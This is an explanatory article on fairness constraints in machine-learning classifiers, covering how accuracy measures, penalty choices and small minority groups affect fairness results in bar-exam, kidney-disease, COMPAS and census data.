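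Narla made the adjustment after training, using ThresholdOptimizer, which sets a separate threshold for each group, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. Both studies therefore let race affect the predictions, but they differ in their fairness measures, labels and goals for the final model.

#### Demographic parity and first attempts

Narla's version has 18,692 students. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) describes a file with the same number, of whom 16,856 (90.2%) passed on the first try. The racial gap in pass rates is also wider in data of this kind. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) found that, in a version with 20,798 students, 92.1% of white students and 72.3% of other students passed.

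Because of that gap, demographic parity, unlike equalized odds, would require changing even a perfect predictor's predictions for about a fifth of the non-white students, lowering overall accuracy by about three points.

Withholding race from the model does little to narrow the gap in predictions. Narla's logistic regression had an initial gap of 0.329 both with and without race as a feature. Other features carry much of the same information. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* used logistic regression to predict from admission test scores and college grades whether students' first-year grades would be above the median. The model's scores predicted race better (AUC 0.89) than they predicted that outcome (0.63) or bar passage (0.76). The dataset was 93% white, partly because many records of non-white students had been lost.

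#### A change of objective

At least 13 of the 14.8 points of lost accuracy must have a cause other than the fairness measure. Predicting that everyone will pass satisfies demographic parity exactly and is right about 90.2% of the time, so the logistic regression need not lose more than about 1.1 points to achieve parity on these data.

Narla identifies a likely reason for the fall in accuracy. The original model used a threshold of 0.5, while ThresholdOptimizer chose thresholds that maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the fraction of truly negative people whom the model predicts negative). The measured fall therefore combines the effects of the fairness adjustment and the change of objective. Separating them would require a model that maximises balanced accuracy without a fairness requirement, which Narla did not run.

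The change matters because so few students fail. There are 9.2 passing students for every failing one, so in balanced accuracy a correct prediction about a failing student counts 9.2 times as much. Without a fairness requirement, it is then best to predict "pass" only if

q > 9.2 × (1 − q)

where q is the student's chance of passing. This puts the threshold at 0.902, the base rate. A student with an 80% chance of passing now gets a prediction of failure, which will be wrong four times out of five. Each such change costs 0.6 correct predictions on average, so applying it to a quarter of the students would lower accuracy by 15 points.

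Balanced accuracy may still be the better goal. A law school that wants to offer extra teaching to students at risk of failing gains nothing from a model that predicts "pass" for everyone. That model has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. However, someone who compares ordinary accuracy before and after switching to balanced accuracy will blame the fairness penalty for errors that come from the new goal.

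Narla's other results fit this explanation. On consumer loans, where 20% of borrowers default, a gradient boosting model, which combines many decision trees, predicted default for less than 4% of borrowers before the adjustment and about 40% after it. The increase was similar in every income group, and the gap between the groups was only 0.024 before the adjustment. On COMPAS, where the two labels are almost equally common and balanced accuracy is therefore close to ordinary accuracy, accuracy fell by at most 3.5 points. A few tiny groups distort the measured gaps in the COMPAS data, however.

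A third model, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), also shows that parity can require little loss of accuracy. On the bar-exam data, it closed almost the same gap as the logistic regression and lost only one point of accuracy.

Narla's bar-exam data come from FairGround, a collection of 44 data sets. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) used the collection to compare seven fairness methods across 136 combinations of data set and protected trait. They scored every model, including the baseline, plain logistic regression, on balanced accuracy, so a high pass rate could not make a constant classifier look accurate. In many cases, a method changed accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01, which Simson and colleagues count as a failure. When fairness improved, predictive performance often declined, and no method was consistently the best.

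## Predicting kidney failure for patient groups of 12%, 4% and 2%

Bechavod and Ligett's penalties compare two groups, but a clinic's patients usually fall into several, some very small. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended penalised logistic regression to several groups at once and used it to predict which patients with chronic kidney disease would develop kidney failure. In the paper's October 2026 revision, the best model kept accuracy at 0.95 and closed the gap for two of three minority groups. A gap of 10 points remained for the third group, Asian patients, who make up 2% of the data.

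The gap is in true positive rates, which medical papers call sensitivity, so it concerns only patients whose kidneys failed. The model compares each minority group with white patients. All groups share one model because the researchers deliberately left race and ethnicity out of the features.

### One penalty per group

The training objective has a separate penalty for each minority group g:

minimise total log loss + Σ λ_g × n_g × (average probability for white cases − average probability for cases in g)

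A case is a patient whose kidneys failed, n_g is the number of patients in group g, and λ_g is that group's penalty weight. The average predicted probability is a surrogate for the true positive rate, which is the share of cases the model flags. The model flags patients whose predicted probability is above 15%.

Bechavod and Ligett penalised the absolute or squared difference, which is smallest when the groups are equal. Nakamoto and colleagues penalise the signed difference. If a minority group does better than white patients on the penalised measure, its term becomes negative, and widening the gap lowers the penalty further. Only the log loss and a sensible choice of λ_g prevent this.

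The advantage of a signed difference is that it splits into one contribution per patient. Agarwal and colleagues had already turned fairness constraints into costs for individual mistakes, and Nakamoto and colleagues adapt that idea. They replace the log loss with the expected number of mistakes, which is 1 − q for a case and q for anyone else, where q is the predicted probability. The penalty then only changes how much it costs to miss each case:

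- minority case: 1 + λ_g × n_g / (number of cases in g)
- white case: 1 − Σ λ_g × n_g / (number of white cases)
- patient without kidney failure: 1

An ordinary logistic regression then uses these costs to weight the training examples. Standard software can fit it quickly, but the result does not exactly minimise the original objective because this step goes back to log loss.

In the formula for minority cases, n_g divided by the number of cases is 1 divided by the base rate, so the group's size cancels out. With λ = 0.1 for every group, the weights would be as follows (the number of Hispanic non-white cases is an estimate from a base rate of 8%):

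| Group | Patients | Share | Cases | Weight of each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 53,793 | 79% | 1,891 | 0.35 |
| Black | 8,178 | 12% | 539 | 2.5 |
| Hispanic non-white | 2,695 | 4% | about 216 | 2.2 |
| Asian | 1,434 | 2% | 104 | 2.4 |

Multiplying by group size, n_g, keeps a few patients from having too much influence on the model. The method of Agarwal and colleagues instead divides a multiplier by the share of the data that has both the group and the label in question. With that method, a multiplier of 0.1 would add about 65 to the weight of each Asian case, instead of 1.4.

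It also gives a small group less influence on the model. At λ = 0.1, the penalty adds a total weight of 143 to the Asian cases and 818 to the Black cases. The Asian group would need a λ 5.7 times as large to have the same total. Each group has its own λ, but Nakamoto and colleagues draw all of them from the same range.

#### What the weights ask of a shared model

Giving cases a weight of W changes the probability that logistic regression learns from q to Wq / (Wq + 1 − q). If the model could treat each group separately, the weights in the table would make it flag Asian patients whose true chance of kidney failure was above about 7%, but white patients only if theirs was above about 34%. Reweighting therefore indirectly pushes the model towards separate thresholds, but a model without race can apply them only to the extent that blood pressure, age and the other features reveal a patient's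 group.

If the penalties are large, with all three λs above about 0.15, the weight of a white patient with kidney failure falls below zero. The formula then changes that patient's label to "no kidney failure", which causes levelling down because missing white cases improves the training objective.

### Choosing the penalty weights

Three groups require three penalty weights. Nakamoto and colleagues draw sets of weights at random, 40 by default in their simulations, and keep the set with the best score. A regular grid of about that size would include only three or four values of each weight, whereas the random draws include 40.

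They score each set by cross-validation, testing on each part (fold) of the data in turn after training on the others. The score combines unfairness and lost accuracy, and lower is better:

α × (unfairness / unfairness without penalty) + (1 − α) × (accuracy lost / (accuracy without penalty − 0.5))

The user chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much fairness matters. When the unpenalised model has an accuracy of 0.95, losing one percentage point of accuracy adds 0.022 to the second fraction. At α = 0.5, that loss is worthwhile if the penalty removes more than 2.2% of the original unfairness. At α = 0.1, the penalty must remove at least 20%.

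The score needs a single number for unfairness, and there are three ways to get one from the groups' gaps. The choice largely decides how much the smallest group matters. Suppose the gaps are zero for Black and Hispanic non-white patients and 10 points for Asian patients:

| Method | Weight of the Asian gap | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Average by population | 12% | 1.2 points |
| Average by group | 33% | 3.3 points |
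| Worst group | 100% | 10 points |

Averaging the gaps by population makes this model look almost perfectly fair. The worst-group method counts only the Asian gap until another group's gap becomes larger. All three methods count a gap as zero if the minority group has a higher true positive rate than white patients.

The 0.5 in the formula is a poor baseline here because it is the accuracy of guessing when the two labels are equally common, and only 4% of these patients had kidney failure. A classifier that predicts "no" for everyone is right about 96% of the time and has no gaps, so this score would rate it above any model with an accuracy of 0.95, whatever the value of α. The search avoids choosing such a classifier only because none of the weights it tries produces one.

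### Simulations with larger and smaller groups

Nakamoto and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people with nine features. Some people belonged to one or more of three overlapping minority groups, and everyone else formed the reference group. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times with new data.

In the first setting, the groups made up 32%, 20% and 37% of the population. At α = 0.5, the penalty reduced average unfairness by 8 points and accuracy by 3. In another setting, where the groups made up only 2%, 2% and 3%, the penalty reduced both unfairness and accuracy by 7 points. Accuracy therefore fell more than twice as much for each point of unfairness removed, and results varied more from run to run.

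A likely reason is that the changed weights benefit fewer people when the groups are small. If the groups overlap only by chance, about two thirds of people in the first setting belong to at least one of them, so a model that suits these groups also suits most of the population. With the small groups, only about 7% do, so a shared model must make its predictions worse for many people to improve them for a few.

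These simulations hardly test the separate problem of having few people in the data. The paper gives each data set one million people, although the reported variation in group sizes fits about 100,000 better. Even with 100,000 people, a 2% group has 2,000 members, and positive labels are common in the simulation. The kidney data, by contrast, have 1,434 Asian patients, of whom only 104 are cases.

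The three ways of combining the gaps gave similar accuracy and similar average unfairness. They differed for the group with the largest gap, which did best under the worst-group method and worst under averaging by population. Trying more sets of penalty weights made the results less variable. Leaving an important feature out of the model generally gave a worse combination of accuracy and fairness.

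### The kidney patients

The clinical data come from the American Family Cohort, a collection of US primary care records. The revised paper covers 67,901 patients, of whom 2,817 developed kidney failure in 2019. All were at least 35 years old and had at least two diagnosis codes for chronic kidney disease and a high blood pressure reading on record. The model used information from 2017 and 2018, including blood pressure, blood sugar, age, sex and other diagnoses.

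One of the most informative features is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. Its lowest recorded value averaged 22 among patients whose kidneys later failed and 50 among the others. But more than half of the patients had no recorded value, and for them the model's only information about eGFR was that it was missing.

The best penalised model matched the unpenalised model's accuracy of 0.95 and removed the gaps for Black and Hispanic non-white patients, but it left the 10-point gap for Asian patients. Other penalty weights reduced that gap to 2–4 points, though the true positive rate across all patients fell from 0.38 to 0.32 or 0.27.

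At 0.38, the model finds about 1,070 of the 2,817 cases. The fall to 0.32 means it finds about 170 fewer, and the fall to 0.27 means about 310 fewer. But reducing the gap for Asian patients from 10 points to 2 means finding at most about eight more Asian cases, unless the rate for white patients also rises.

#### How the score affected the smallest group

An earlier version of the paper had nearly the same data, with 67,397 patients, and used three folds. Its results show how the choice of score affected each group. Gaps are in percentage points:

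| How the score combined the gaps | Accuracy | True positive rate | Black gap | Hispanic non-white gap | Asian gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.95 | 0.36 | 6 | 7 | 24 |
| Either average, α = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Average by group, α = 0.2 or 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Either average, α = 0.4 or more | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Worst group, α = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 6 | 7 | 17 |
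| Worst group, α = 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Worst group, α = 0.7 or more | 0.91 | 0.33 | 8 | 13 | 0 |

With both kinds of average, the resulting models closed the gaps for the two larger minorities but left Asian patients with gaps of 17 to 23 points. Nakamoto and colleagues report that average unfairness fell by 78% for the model in the second row. That average is weighted by population, so the Asian gap hardly affects it. If each group counts equally, the reduction is about half.

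The worst-group score did eventually close the Asian gap, but the model then found fewer cases in the other two minorities. The overall rate and the gaps imply that the last model found roughly 28% of Black cases and 23% of Hispanic non-white cases, compared with 34% and 36% without a penalty. Most minority patients were therefore worse off, even though the largest gap had fallen from 24 points to 13.

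### Why accuracy hides the damage

If the model missed 310 more cases and nothing else changed, its accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point, because 310 is a small fraction of 67,901. Accuracy can even rise while the model becomes less useful, if false alarms fall by more than missed cases rise.

Even the unpenalised model is slightly less accurate than the constant classifier. Nakamoto and colleagues accept this because treating a patient who doesn't need it does less harm than missing one who does. Their threshold of 0.15 implies that a missed case is 0.85/0.15, or 5.7, times as bad as a false alarm. A patient with a 20% chance of kidney failure is therefore worth flagging, even though four out of five such patients will not develop it.

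Counting mistakes this way reverses the comparison. With an accuracy of 0.95 and a true positive rate of 0.38, a model misses about 1,750 cases and raises about 1,650 false alarms. Together, these errors are equivalent to about 11,500 false alarms, compared with about 16,000 for predicting "no" for everyone. Judging a fairness penalty for a rare outcome requires a measure like this, or at least the true positive rate alongside accuracy.

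### About 100 cases in five folds

The Asian group's true positive rate depends only on its 104 cases, not on the other 1,330 Asian patients. In the revised paper's five-fold cross-validation, each fold contains about 21 of these cases, so classifying one case differently changes the fold's rate by almost five percentage points. If the underlying rate were 30%, chance alone would typically move the measured rate by about ten points in a single fold and about 4.5 points over all 104 cases.

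The search for penalty weights depends on these noisy rates. When it compares many sets of weights, one can score best just because it happens to fit the test folds. Noise affects the worst-group score most, since that score may depend entirely on the gap for Asian patients. The population-weighted average is much more stable, but only because it gives that gap so little weight.

The earlier version's results show signs of this noise. When averaging by group, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 should have produced a fairer model, but accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and the gap for Asian patients widened from 19 points to 23, while the other gaps stayed at zero. The second model's reported results are worse on both accuracy and fairness, so it was probably selected because results on the folds differed from the final results.

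The remaining gap for Asian patients also changed between versions of the paper, from 19 points in the best earlier model to 10 in the best revised one, although the number of Asian patients rose by only seven. With 104 cases, nine points is about nine patients, so the change could be largely due to chance, though the number of folds also changed and may also have contributed.

Nakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be highly variable for small groups, and that other methods may then do better.

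### The reductions methods on the same patients

For comparison, Nakamoto and colleagues ran two versions of Agarwal and colleagues' method using the open-source software library Fairlearn. Both did badly. In the revised paper, one version had a true positive rate of 0.14 or 0.04, depending on its settings. At the lower rate, it found only about 110 of the 2,817 cases. The other had an accuracy of 0.40, which means at least 37,900 false alarms.

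The version with the low true positive rates trains a series of models, each time increasing the penalty for mistakes that contribute to the worst violation of the fairness limit. The final classifier picks one of these models at random for each prediction. Agarwal and colleagues prove that its fairness on new data approaches its fairness on the training data as the number of people in each group with each label grows. For most types of model, the possible gap between the two shrinks with the square root of that number, so it is about four times as large for Asian cases as for white cases.

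A difference in thresholds may explain part of the poor result. Fairlearn is designed to use predictions of 0 or 1 from the underlying model, which logistic regression software normally makes with a threshold of 0.5. Few patients have a predicted chance of kidney failure above 50%, so this threshold would miss most cases even without a fairness constraint. In the earlier version of the paper, the looser of two limits gave an accuracy of 0.96 and a true positive rate of 0.15, as one would expect from a threshold of 0.5.

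The other version is a grid search, which trains one model for each combination of multipliers in a fixed set and then chooses among the models. Fairlearn tries only ten combinations by default. Agarwal and colleagues considered grid search infeasible for more than two groups because the number of combinations grows too quickly. With three minority groups, ten combinations allow only about two values of each multiplier.

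Nakamoto and colleagues tried three settings for how strongly the grid search should favour fairness. But in Fairlearn, that setting only affects which of the ten finished models is selected, so different values can give identical results. The selection rule minimises a weighted sum of the error rate and the violation of the fairness constraint. It should therefore select a model that predicts "no" for everyone, which is wrong 4% of the time and has no violation, over one that is wrong 60% of the time. Either none of the ten models performed nearly as well as predicting "no" for everyone, or the software selected the model at one threshold and the researchers evaluated it at another.

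The comparison is weak evidence against the reductions approach because the researchers tuned the penalty weights of their own method but mostly kept the software's defaults for the alternatives. In the simulations, which used similar settings, the reductions methods also never beat the new method on both accuracy and average fairness.

None of these results include American Indian and Alaska Native patients or Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, two groups with known disparities in kidney disease. The researchers had too few patients in either group to give it a penalty or report its gap. A shared model would still apply the new weights to these patients, so closing the other groups' gaps could have widened theirs without anyone noticing.

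## What happens as the minority gets smaller

A smaller group means fewer decisions to change but also less data for working out which ones. Two findings that appear to conflict can therefore both be true. One study found that fairness reduced accuracy less as the disadvantaged group shrank, and another found that a fairness method gave unstable results when one group was very small.

### Fewer decisions to change

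In *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) study cases where the number of positive decisions is fixed, as when a university has a set number of places. They trained a model that combines many decision trees, then gave each group its own threshold. With places for 20% of applicants, for example, demographic parity means selecting the top-scoring 20% of each group. They measured the performance lost to fairness by comparing this with selecting the top 20% overall.

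To isolate the effect of group size, researchers randomly removed some of the women from census income data on 48,842 people, 33% of whom were women. The accuracy lost to the fairness penalty fell consistently as the group shrank, for both demographic parity and equal opportunity.

If the minority makes up a share p of applicants, the groups' positive rates differ by Δ, and the total number of places is fixed, parity requires moving places equal to a fraction p(1 − p)Δ of all applicants from one group to the other. For a 10-point difference, that is 2.5% of applicants when the groups are the same size, but only about 0.5% when the minority share is 5%.

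Results from two of their data sets roughly fit the formula. The gap in base rates is about 20 points in both the census data and the bar-exam data, but the smaller group makes up 33% of the census data and 16% of the bar-exam data. Averaged over all possible numbers of places, demographic parity lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on the census data and 0.7 on the bar-exam data. The ratio of these losses is 0.64, and the ratio of the two values of p(1 − p) is 0.60. However, the data sets differ in other ways, and Goethals and colleagues warn against attributing the difference in accuracy loss to any single factor.

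They also conclude that accuracy can't fall by more than the smallest group's share of the data, because the number of places that move can't exceed the number of people in that group. This limit should be twice as high, because moving one place changes two decisions and can cause two errors. Suppose the 5% minority are all truly positive, everyone else is truly negative, and there are places for 5% of people. A perfect model gives every place to the minority. Under demographic parity, the minority keeps only 5% of the places, and accuracy falls by 9.5 points. The corrected limit, twice the group's share, still approaches zero as the group shrinks.

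The overall true positive rate can fall much further, by up to p divided by the base rate. With a 5% minority and a base rate of 10%, that is a fall of up to 50 percentage points.

Two aspects of the experiment make small groups look easier to handle than they often are. First, removing women at random leaves a group that is smaller but otherwise similar, whereas a real minority may be harder to predict. When Goethals and colleagues added noise only to the disadvantaged group's features, enforcing fairness reduced performance more, especially for equal opportunity. Second, demographic parity doesn't depend on true labels, so selecting the top 20% of each group achieves it exactly, however small the group. But criteria that compare error rates require estimates from labelled data.

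### Too little data to set a threshold

The unstable results come from *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022). Predictive parity holds when the people predicted positive are equally likely to be truly positive in both groups. The paper's method estimates each person's probability of being truly positive, then sets a separate threshold for each group.

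Zeng and colleagues simulated people with two features, in groups with base rates of 20% and 60%. They trained logistic regression on 25,000 people, tested it on 5,000, and repeated this 100 times for each of several group sizes. The method's performance was unstable when the group with the lower base rate was very small, but it improved rapidly as that group grew. They attribute the instability to poor estimates of the small group's probabilities.

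Overall accuracy was also lower when this group was small, which they explain in the same way. But this group's outcomes are also easier to predict. The formulas for their simulation imply that the best possible rule is right 81% of the time in this group and 71% in the other, so overall accuracy would rise with the group's share even if every estimate were perfect.

Requiring fairness barely lowers the best achievable accuracy in these simulations. With a minority share of 30% and the same two base rates, the best fair rule is 77.8% accurate and the best unconstrained rule is 78.1% accurate. The difficulty is finding the fair rule from limited data.

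A gap can easily appear by chance. In another of their simulations, both groups had a base rate of 20%, and the best unconstrained rule already satisfied predictive parity exactly. Yet the average gap on test data was 4.6 points for ordinary logistic regression and 4.9 after the fairness adjustment. Each test set had about 1,500 minority members, but the best rule would predict positive for only about 92 of them. With so few positive predictions, chance alone produces an average gap of about 4.8 points.

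### How large a chance gap can be

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its random error. For a rate r measured on m people, it is

standard error = √(r(1 − r)/m)

In the earlier example of 10,000 people, with a 5% minority and a base rate of 10% in both groups, the minority has 50 truly positive members and the majority has 950. If the model's true positive rate is 0.6 in each group, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 0.07, for the minority and 0.016 for the majority. The standard error of the difference between the groups is 0.071.

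A model that treats the two groups equally well would therefore show a gap of more than five points in almost half of such samples, and more than ten points in about one in six. If a fairness constraint allows a gap of at most five points, training will often reduce a gap that is due only to chance. The resulting model will then tend to have a real gap in the opposite direction when it is applied to new people.

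Such a correction can also affect many people. Closing a seven-point gap takes three or four changed predictions among the minority's 50 positives, or about 67 among the majority's 950, but a model shared by both groups usually can't change just the three or four.

The next table uses the same 10,000 people and varies the minority share. The second column shows how many places a group-aware rule must move to close a ten-point gap in positive rates.

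| Minority share | Places to move | Truly positive minority members | Standard error of their true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 500 | 2.2 points |
| 20% | 160 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 5% | 48 | 50 | 6.9 points |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 15.5 points |

Between the first row and the last, the number of places to move falls by a factor of 25, while the standard error becomes seven times as large. Fairness can therefore become harder to achieve in practice as the minority shrinks, even though fewer places have to move.

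More data reduces the standard error, which depends on the number of people in the group, not their share of the total. With a million people, a 5% minority would have 5,000 truly positive members and a standard error of 0.7 points. But more data would not remove the lender's 15-point loss from using a shared model, because that example already assumed unlimited data. The loss from using a shared model can also grow as groups shrink, as it did in the kidney researchers' simulations.

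### A large error that barely affects the total

Even with perfect estimates, demographic parity can require many errors in a small group. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ difference in base rates

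The proof has two steps:

1. A group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and the fraction of its members whom the model predicts positive. If 30% of a group are truly positive and the model predicts positive for only 10%, it must miss at least 20% of the group.
2. Demographic parity gives both groups the same positive rate. Whatever that rate is, its distances from the two base rates add up to at least the difference between them.

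The group sizes do not appear in this bound, but they do affect overall accuracy. Suppose the base rate is 10% in the majority and 30% in a 5% minority. These are the lowest possible error rates for two ways of achieving parity:

| Positive rate in both groups | Majority error | Minority error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 20% | 1% |
| 30% | 20% | 0% | 19% |

A method that maximises overall accuracy will choose the first row. The resulting model is 99% accurate overall but misclassifies a fifth of the minority, including two thirds of its truly positive members. Zhao and Gordon note that overall error can stay small even when the minority's error is large.

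*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) extends the result to numerical predictions. If the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, the groups' average absolute errors must add up to at least the difference between their average outcomes. This limit therefore also applies when a model reports probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions.

The bound is less useful when a model already makes many errors. In the lender example, the base rates are 56% and 32%, so under parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 24 points. The original model was wrong about 20% of each group, for a total of 40 points, so the bound does not explain the further loss under parity. The bound also does not apply to equalized odds.

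### Parity in training but not on new data

A model trained to satisfy equalized odds may seem fair only because it has memorised the few minority members in its training data. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this on simulated data with two features and 2,500 people, half of whom were used for training. The minority share was 20%, and 90% of the minority had a positive label. Minority members with a negative label therefore made up 2% of the data, or about 25 people in each training set.

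The model was a small neural network with three hidden layers, which can memorise individual cases more easily than a logistic regression with two features. Without a fairness constraint, it correctly classified 52% of the truly negative minority members in the training data and 86% of those in the majority. When Chang and Shokri applied the method of Agarwal and colleagues during training, accuracy on the training data rose to 80% for the minority subgroup and fell to 80% for the majority one. But on new data, the constrained model correctly classified only 49% of the minority subgroup, compared with 79% of the majority one.

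Chang and Shokri checked for memorisation by comparing the model's loss on a person with and without that person in the training data. For the small subgroup, this difference was about twice as large with the fairness constraint as without it. The constraint also made it easier to tell from the model's output which members of the subgroup had been in the training data. This privacy risk grew as the minority's share fell.

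They found similar problems on real data with decision trees, which can also memorise individual cases. In the table below, a subgroup is the people in one group with the same true label, and the gap is the difference between groups in true positive rate or false positive rate, whichever is larger. The arrows show the effect of the strictest constraint.

| Data (protected trait) | Smallest subgroup in training | Gap on training data | Gap on new data |
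|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | about 25 people | 0.373 → 0.001 | 0.430 → 0.275 |
| Bank marketing (age) | about 85 | 0.063 → 0.001 | 0.074 → 0.066 |
| Bar exam (race) | about 190 | 0.236 → 0.002 | 0.165 → 0.112 |
| COMPAS (race) | about 340 | 0.097 → 0.002 | 0.133 → 0.067 |

The constraint nearly eliminated every gap on the training data. On new data, it removed half of the gap for COMPAS, whose smallest subgroup was larger than those of the other three data sets, and between a tenth and about a third of the gap for the others. Four data sets are too few to establish a precise relationship with subgroup size, but they show that a gap measured on training data can be very misleading. A logistic regression with few features is less able to memorise its training data, but the risk of memorising increases if it has many features and the group is small.

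#### A 37-point fall in another group's accuracy

Chang and Shokri also tried adjusting the neural network's decisions after training, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. This equalised the error rates very differently. On the training data, accuracy for truly negative minority members fell slightly, from 52.2% to 48.4%. For truly negative majority members, who made up 40% of the data, it fell from 85.6% to the same 48.4%. This subgroup's accuracy fell almost as much on new data, from 84.7% to 47.9%. Weighted by subgroup size, overall accuracy on new data fell from about 86% to 72%.

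This differs from the finding that group-aware rules lose little accuracy when the minority is small, because equalized odds requires both true positive rates and false positive rates to match. If only the true positive rates must match, adjusting the minority's threshold is enough. But if the model's scores separate positives from negatives less well in the minority, there may be no minority threshold that matches both of the majority's rates. The majority's predictions then have to get worse, and the resulting loss of accuracy does not shrink as the minority gets smaller.

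The adjustment also relied on very little data. The smallest subgroup had about 25 people, so the standard error of its estimated accuracy in a single training set was about ten percentage points. The method still used that estimate to set the error rate for about 500 people in the majority whose true label was negative.

### Eight defendants who changed the result

Small groups can distort a result even if the model is sound. Narla measured demographic parity on COMPAS as the difference between the highest and lowest positive rates among six racial groups. The test data had 1,235 defendants, including seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Setting a separate threshold for each group appeared to increase the gap for logistic regression from 0.545 to 0.714.

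Narla then repeated the measurement using only groups with at least 30 people in the test data. This removed just eight defendants, but the result reversed, and the gap fell from 0.385 to 0.187.

The figure of 0.714 is five sevenths, rounded to three decimal places. In a group of seven, each changed prediction moves the positive rate by about 14 points. If a group has only one defendant, its rate can only be 0% or 100%, so when the larger groups have positive rates of about 40%, the measured gap is at least about 40 points. Only a model that gave nearly everyone the same prediction could bring the gap close to zero.

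The same problem affected census income data with 20,000 test records. Two categories totaling 30 people made the gap for logistic regression appear to grow from 0.301 to 0.348. Without them, the gap fell from 0.301 to 0.114. Once Narla excluded the smallest groups, the constraint reduced the gap for all six models across both data sets, up from two.

Differences in error rates are even harder to measure. One person can't be both truly positive and truly negative, so a group of one always lacks either a true positive rate or a false positive rate. Brzezinski and colleagues examined every possible set of results for 56 people, more than 553 million in all. When one group had only two members, the difference in true positive rates was undefined in about 30% of the possible results, nearly always because neither member was truly positive. The difference in overall positive rates is undefined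 only if a group has no members.

Requiring at least 30 people per group removes the most extreme distortions, but much of the noise remains. A positive rate of 40% in a group of 30 still has a standard error of nine percentage points. Excluding smaller groups also means that nobody checks how the model treats them, so researchers should at least report how many people they left out.

### Extra margins for rare groups

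One proposed remedy is to train the model under stricter requirements for rare groups. *FIFA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) subtracts a margin from the score for each person's correct label during training, so the model must favor that label more strongly. This makes the prediction more likely to hold for similar people outside the training data. Rarer labels get larger margins. In the simplest version, a label with a sixteenth as many people as another gets twice the margin. The smaller group within each label can also receive an extra margin, which the researchers tune.

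The method was designed mainly for large neural networks but was also tested with logistic regression, in combination with the method of Agarwal and colleagues. On census income data, under the strictest of three fairness limits, its margins reduced the violation of equalized odds on test data from 6.7% to 2.8%. On Dutch census data, the violation barely changed, from 4.4% to 4.35%. Women make up half of the Dutch data, so there was less imbalance to correct.

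The census result probably overstates the benefit. Deng and colleagues reported the settings that performed best on the test data, and their method had more settings to choose from than the standard one. With the margins, the violation was also much larger on the training data (7.9%) than on the test data (2.8%), which suggests that chance contributed to the low test figure.

Newer methods still have to account for group size. In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to separate information about the protected group from the information it uses for prediction. They prove a limit on the remaining gap between groups' average scores, but the limit contains a factor that can be as large as √2 divided by the smallest group's share, which is 2.8 for two equal groups and 28 for a 5% minority. With two groups, the measure of dependence in their proof contains the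 factor p(1 − p), as does the covariance that Zafar and colleagues limited.

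## Closing the gap by making the better-off group worse off

A gap between two groups can close because the lower rate rises or because the higher rate falls. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argued that fairness methods often rely on lowering the higher rate, which is called levelling down. They object to cases where the better-off group loses and the worse-off group gains nothing from it.

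### Which group moves

A penalty on the absolute difference between two groups' positive rates treats lowering the higher rate the same as raising the lower one, so training makes whichever change adds least to the total loss.

With a group-aware rule, each group's threshold moves away from 0.5 by an amount inversely proportional to the group's size, as explained earlier. A simple case shows how much of a gap each group then closes. Suppose 1% of each group falls into every one-point band of probability around 0.5. Moving a group's threshold by t then changes its positive rate by t and adds t² errors per member. If the disadvantaged group makes up a share a of the data, and its rate rises by u while the other group's falls by v, the added errors per person are

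a × u² + (1 − a) × v²

To close a gap of Δ, u and v must add up to Δ. The errors are then lowest when u = (1 − a)Δ and v = aΔ. For a gap of 20 points, this gives:

| Disadvantaged group's share | Its rate rises by | The other rate falls by | Accuracy lost | Accuracy lost if only the lower rate moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 points | 1 point | 0.19 points | 0.20 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 10 points | 1.0 point | 2.0 points |
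| 95% | 1 point | 19 points | 0.19 points | 3.8 points |

If the smaller group started with the lower rate, there is hardly any levelling down, and avoiding it entirely barely reduces accuracy. If the smaller group started with the higher rate, it loses nearly all of its advantage, as the youngest and oldest clients did in the bank data. The larger group's rate changes more if many of its members are close to the threshold. But for it to change as much as the rate of a 5% minority, the proportion of the larger group near the threshold would have to be 19 times the minority's proportion.

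A shared model can't adjust the groups separately, so a large group can lose much more. The lender's parity model cut the majority's true positive rate from 0.86 to 0.63, although the minority was only 5% of applicants. Mittelstadt and colleagues' objection less clearly applies to this loss, because the model could approve more of the minority only if it stopped using credit history, which also hurt the majority.

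### The cancer-screening example

Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate their argument with an imaginary system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and more often misses cases among Black patients. Suppose 1,000 white patients and 100 Black patients will develop cancer, and the system flags 800 of the white patients and 60 of the Black patients.

The designers start by flagging more of the Black patients whose predictions are least certain. This finds ten more cancers and causes some false alarms. Once the true positive rate for Black patients reaches 70%, the designers decide that further false alarms would be unacceptable, but a gap of ten points remains. They can still close it by clearing white patients whose predictions are uncertain, until the system flags only 700 of the 1,000 white patients with cancer. This second step makes the true positive rates equal, but it causes the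 system to miss 100 more cancers among white patients and finds no more among Black patients.

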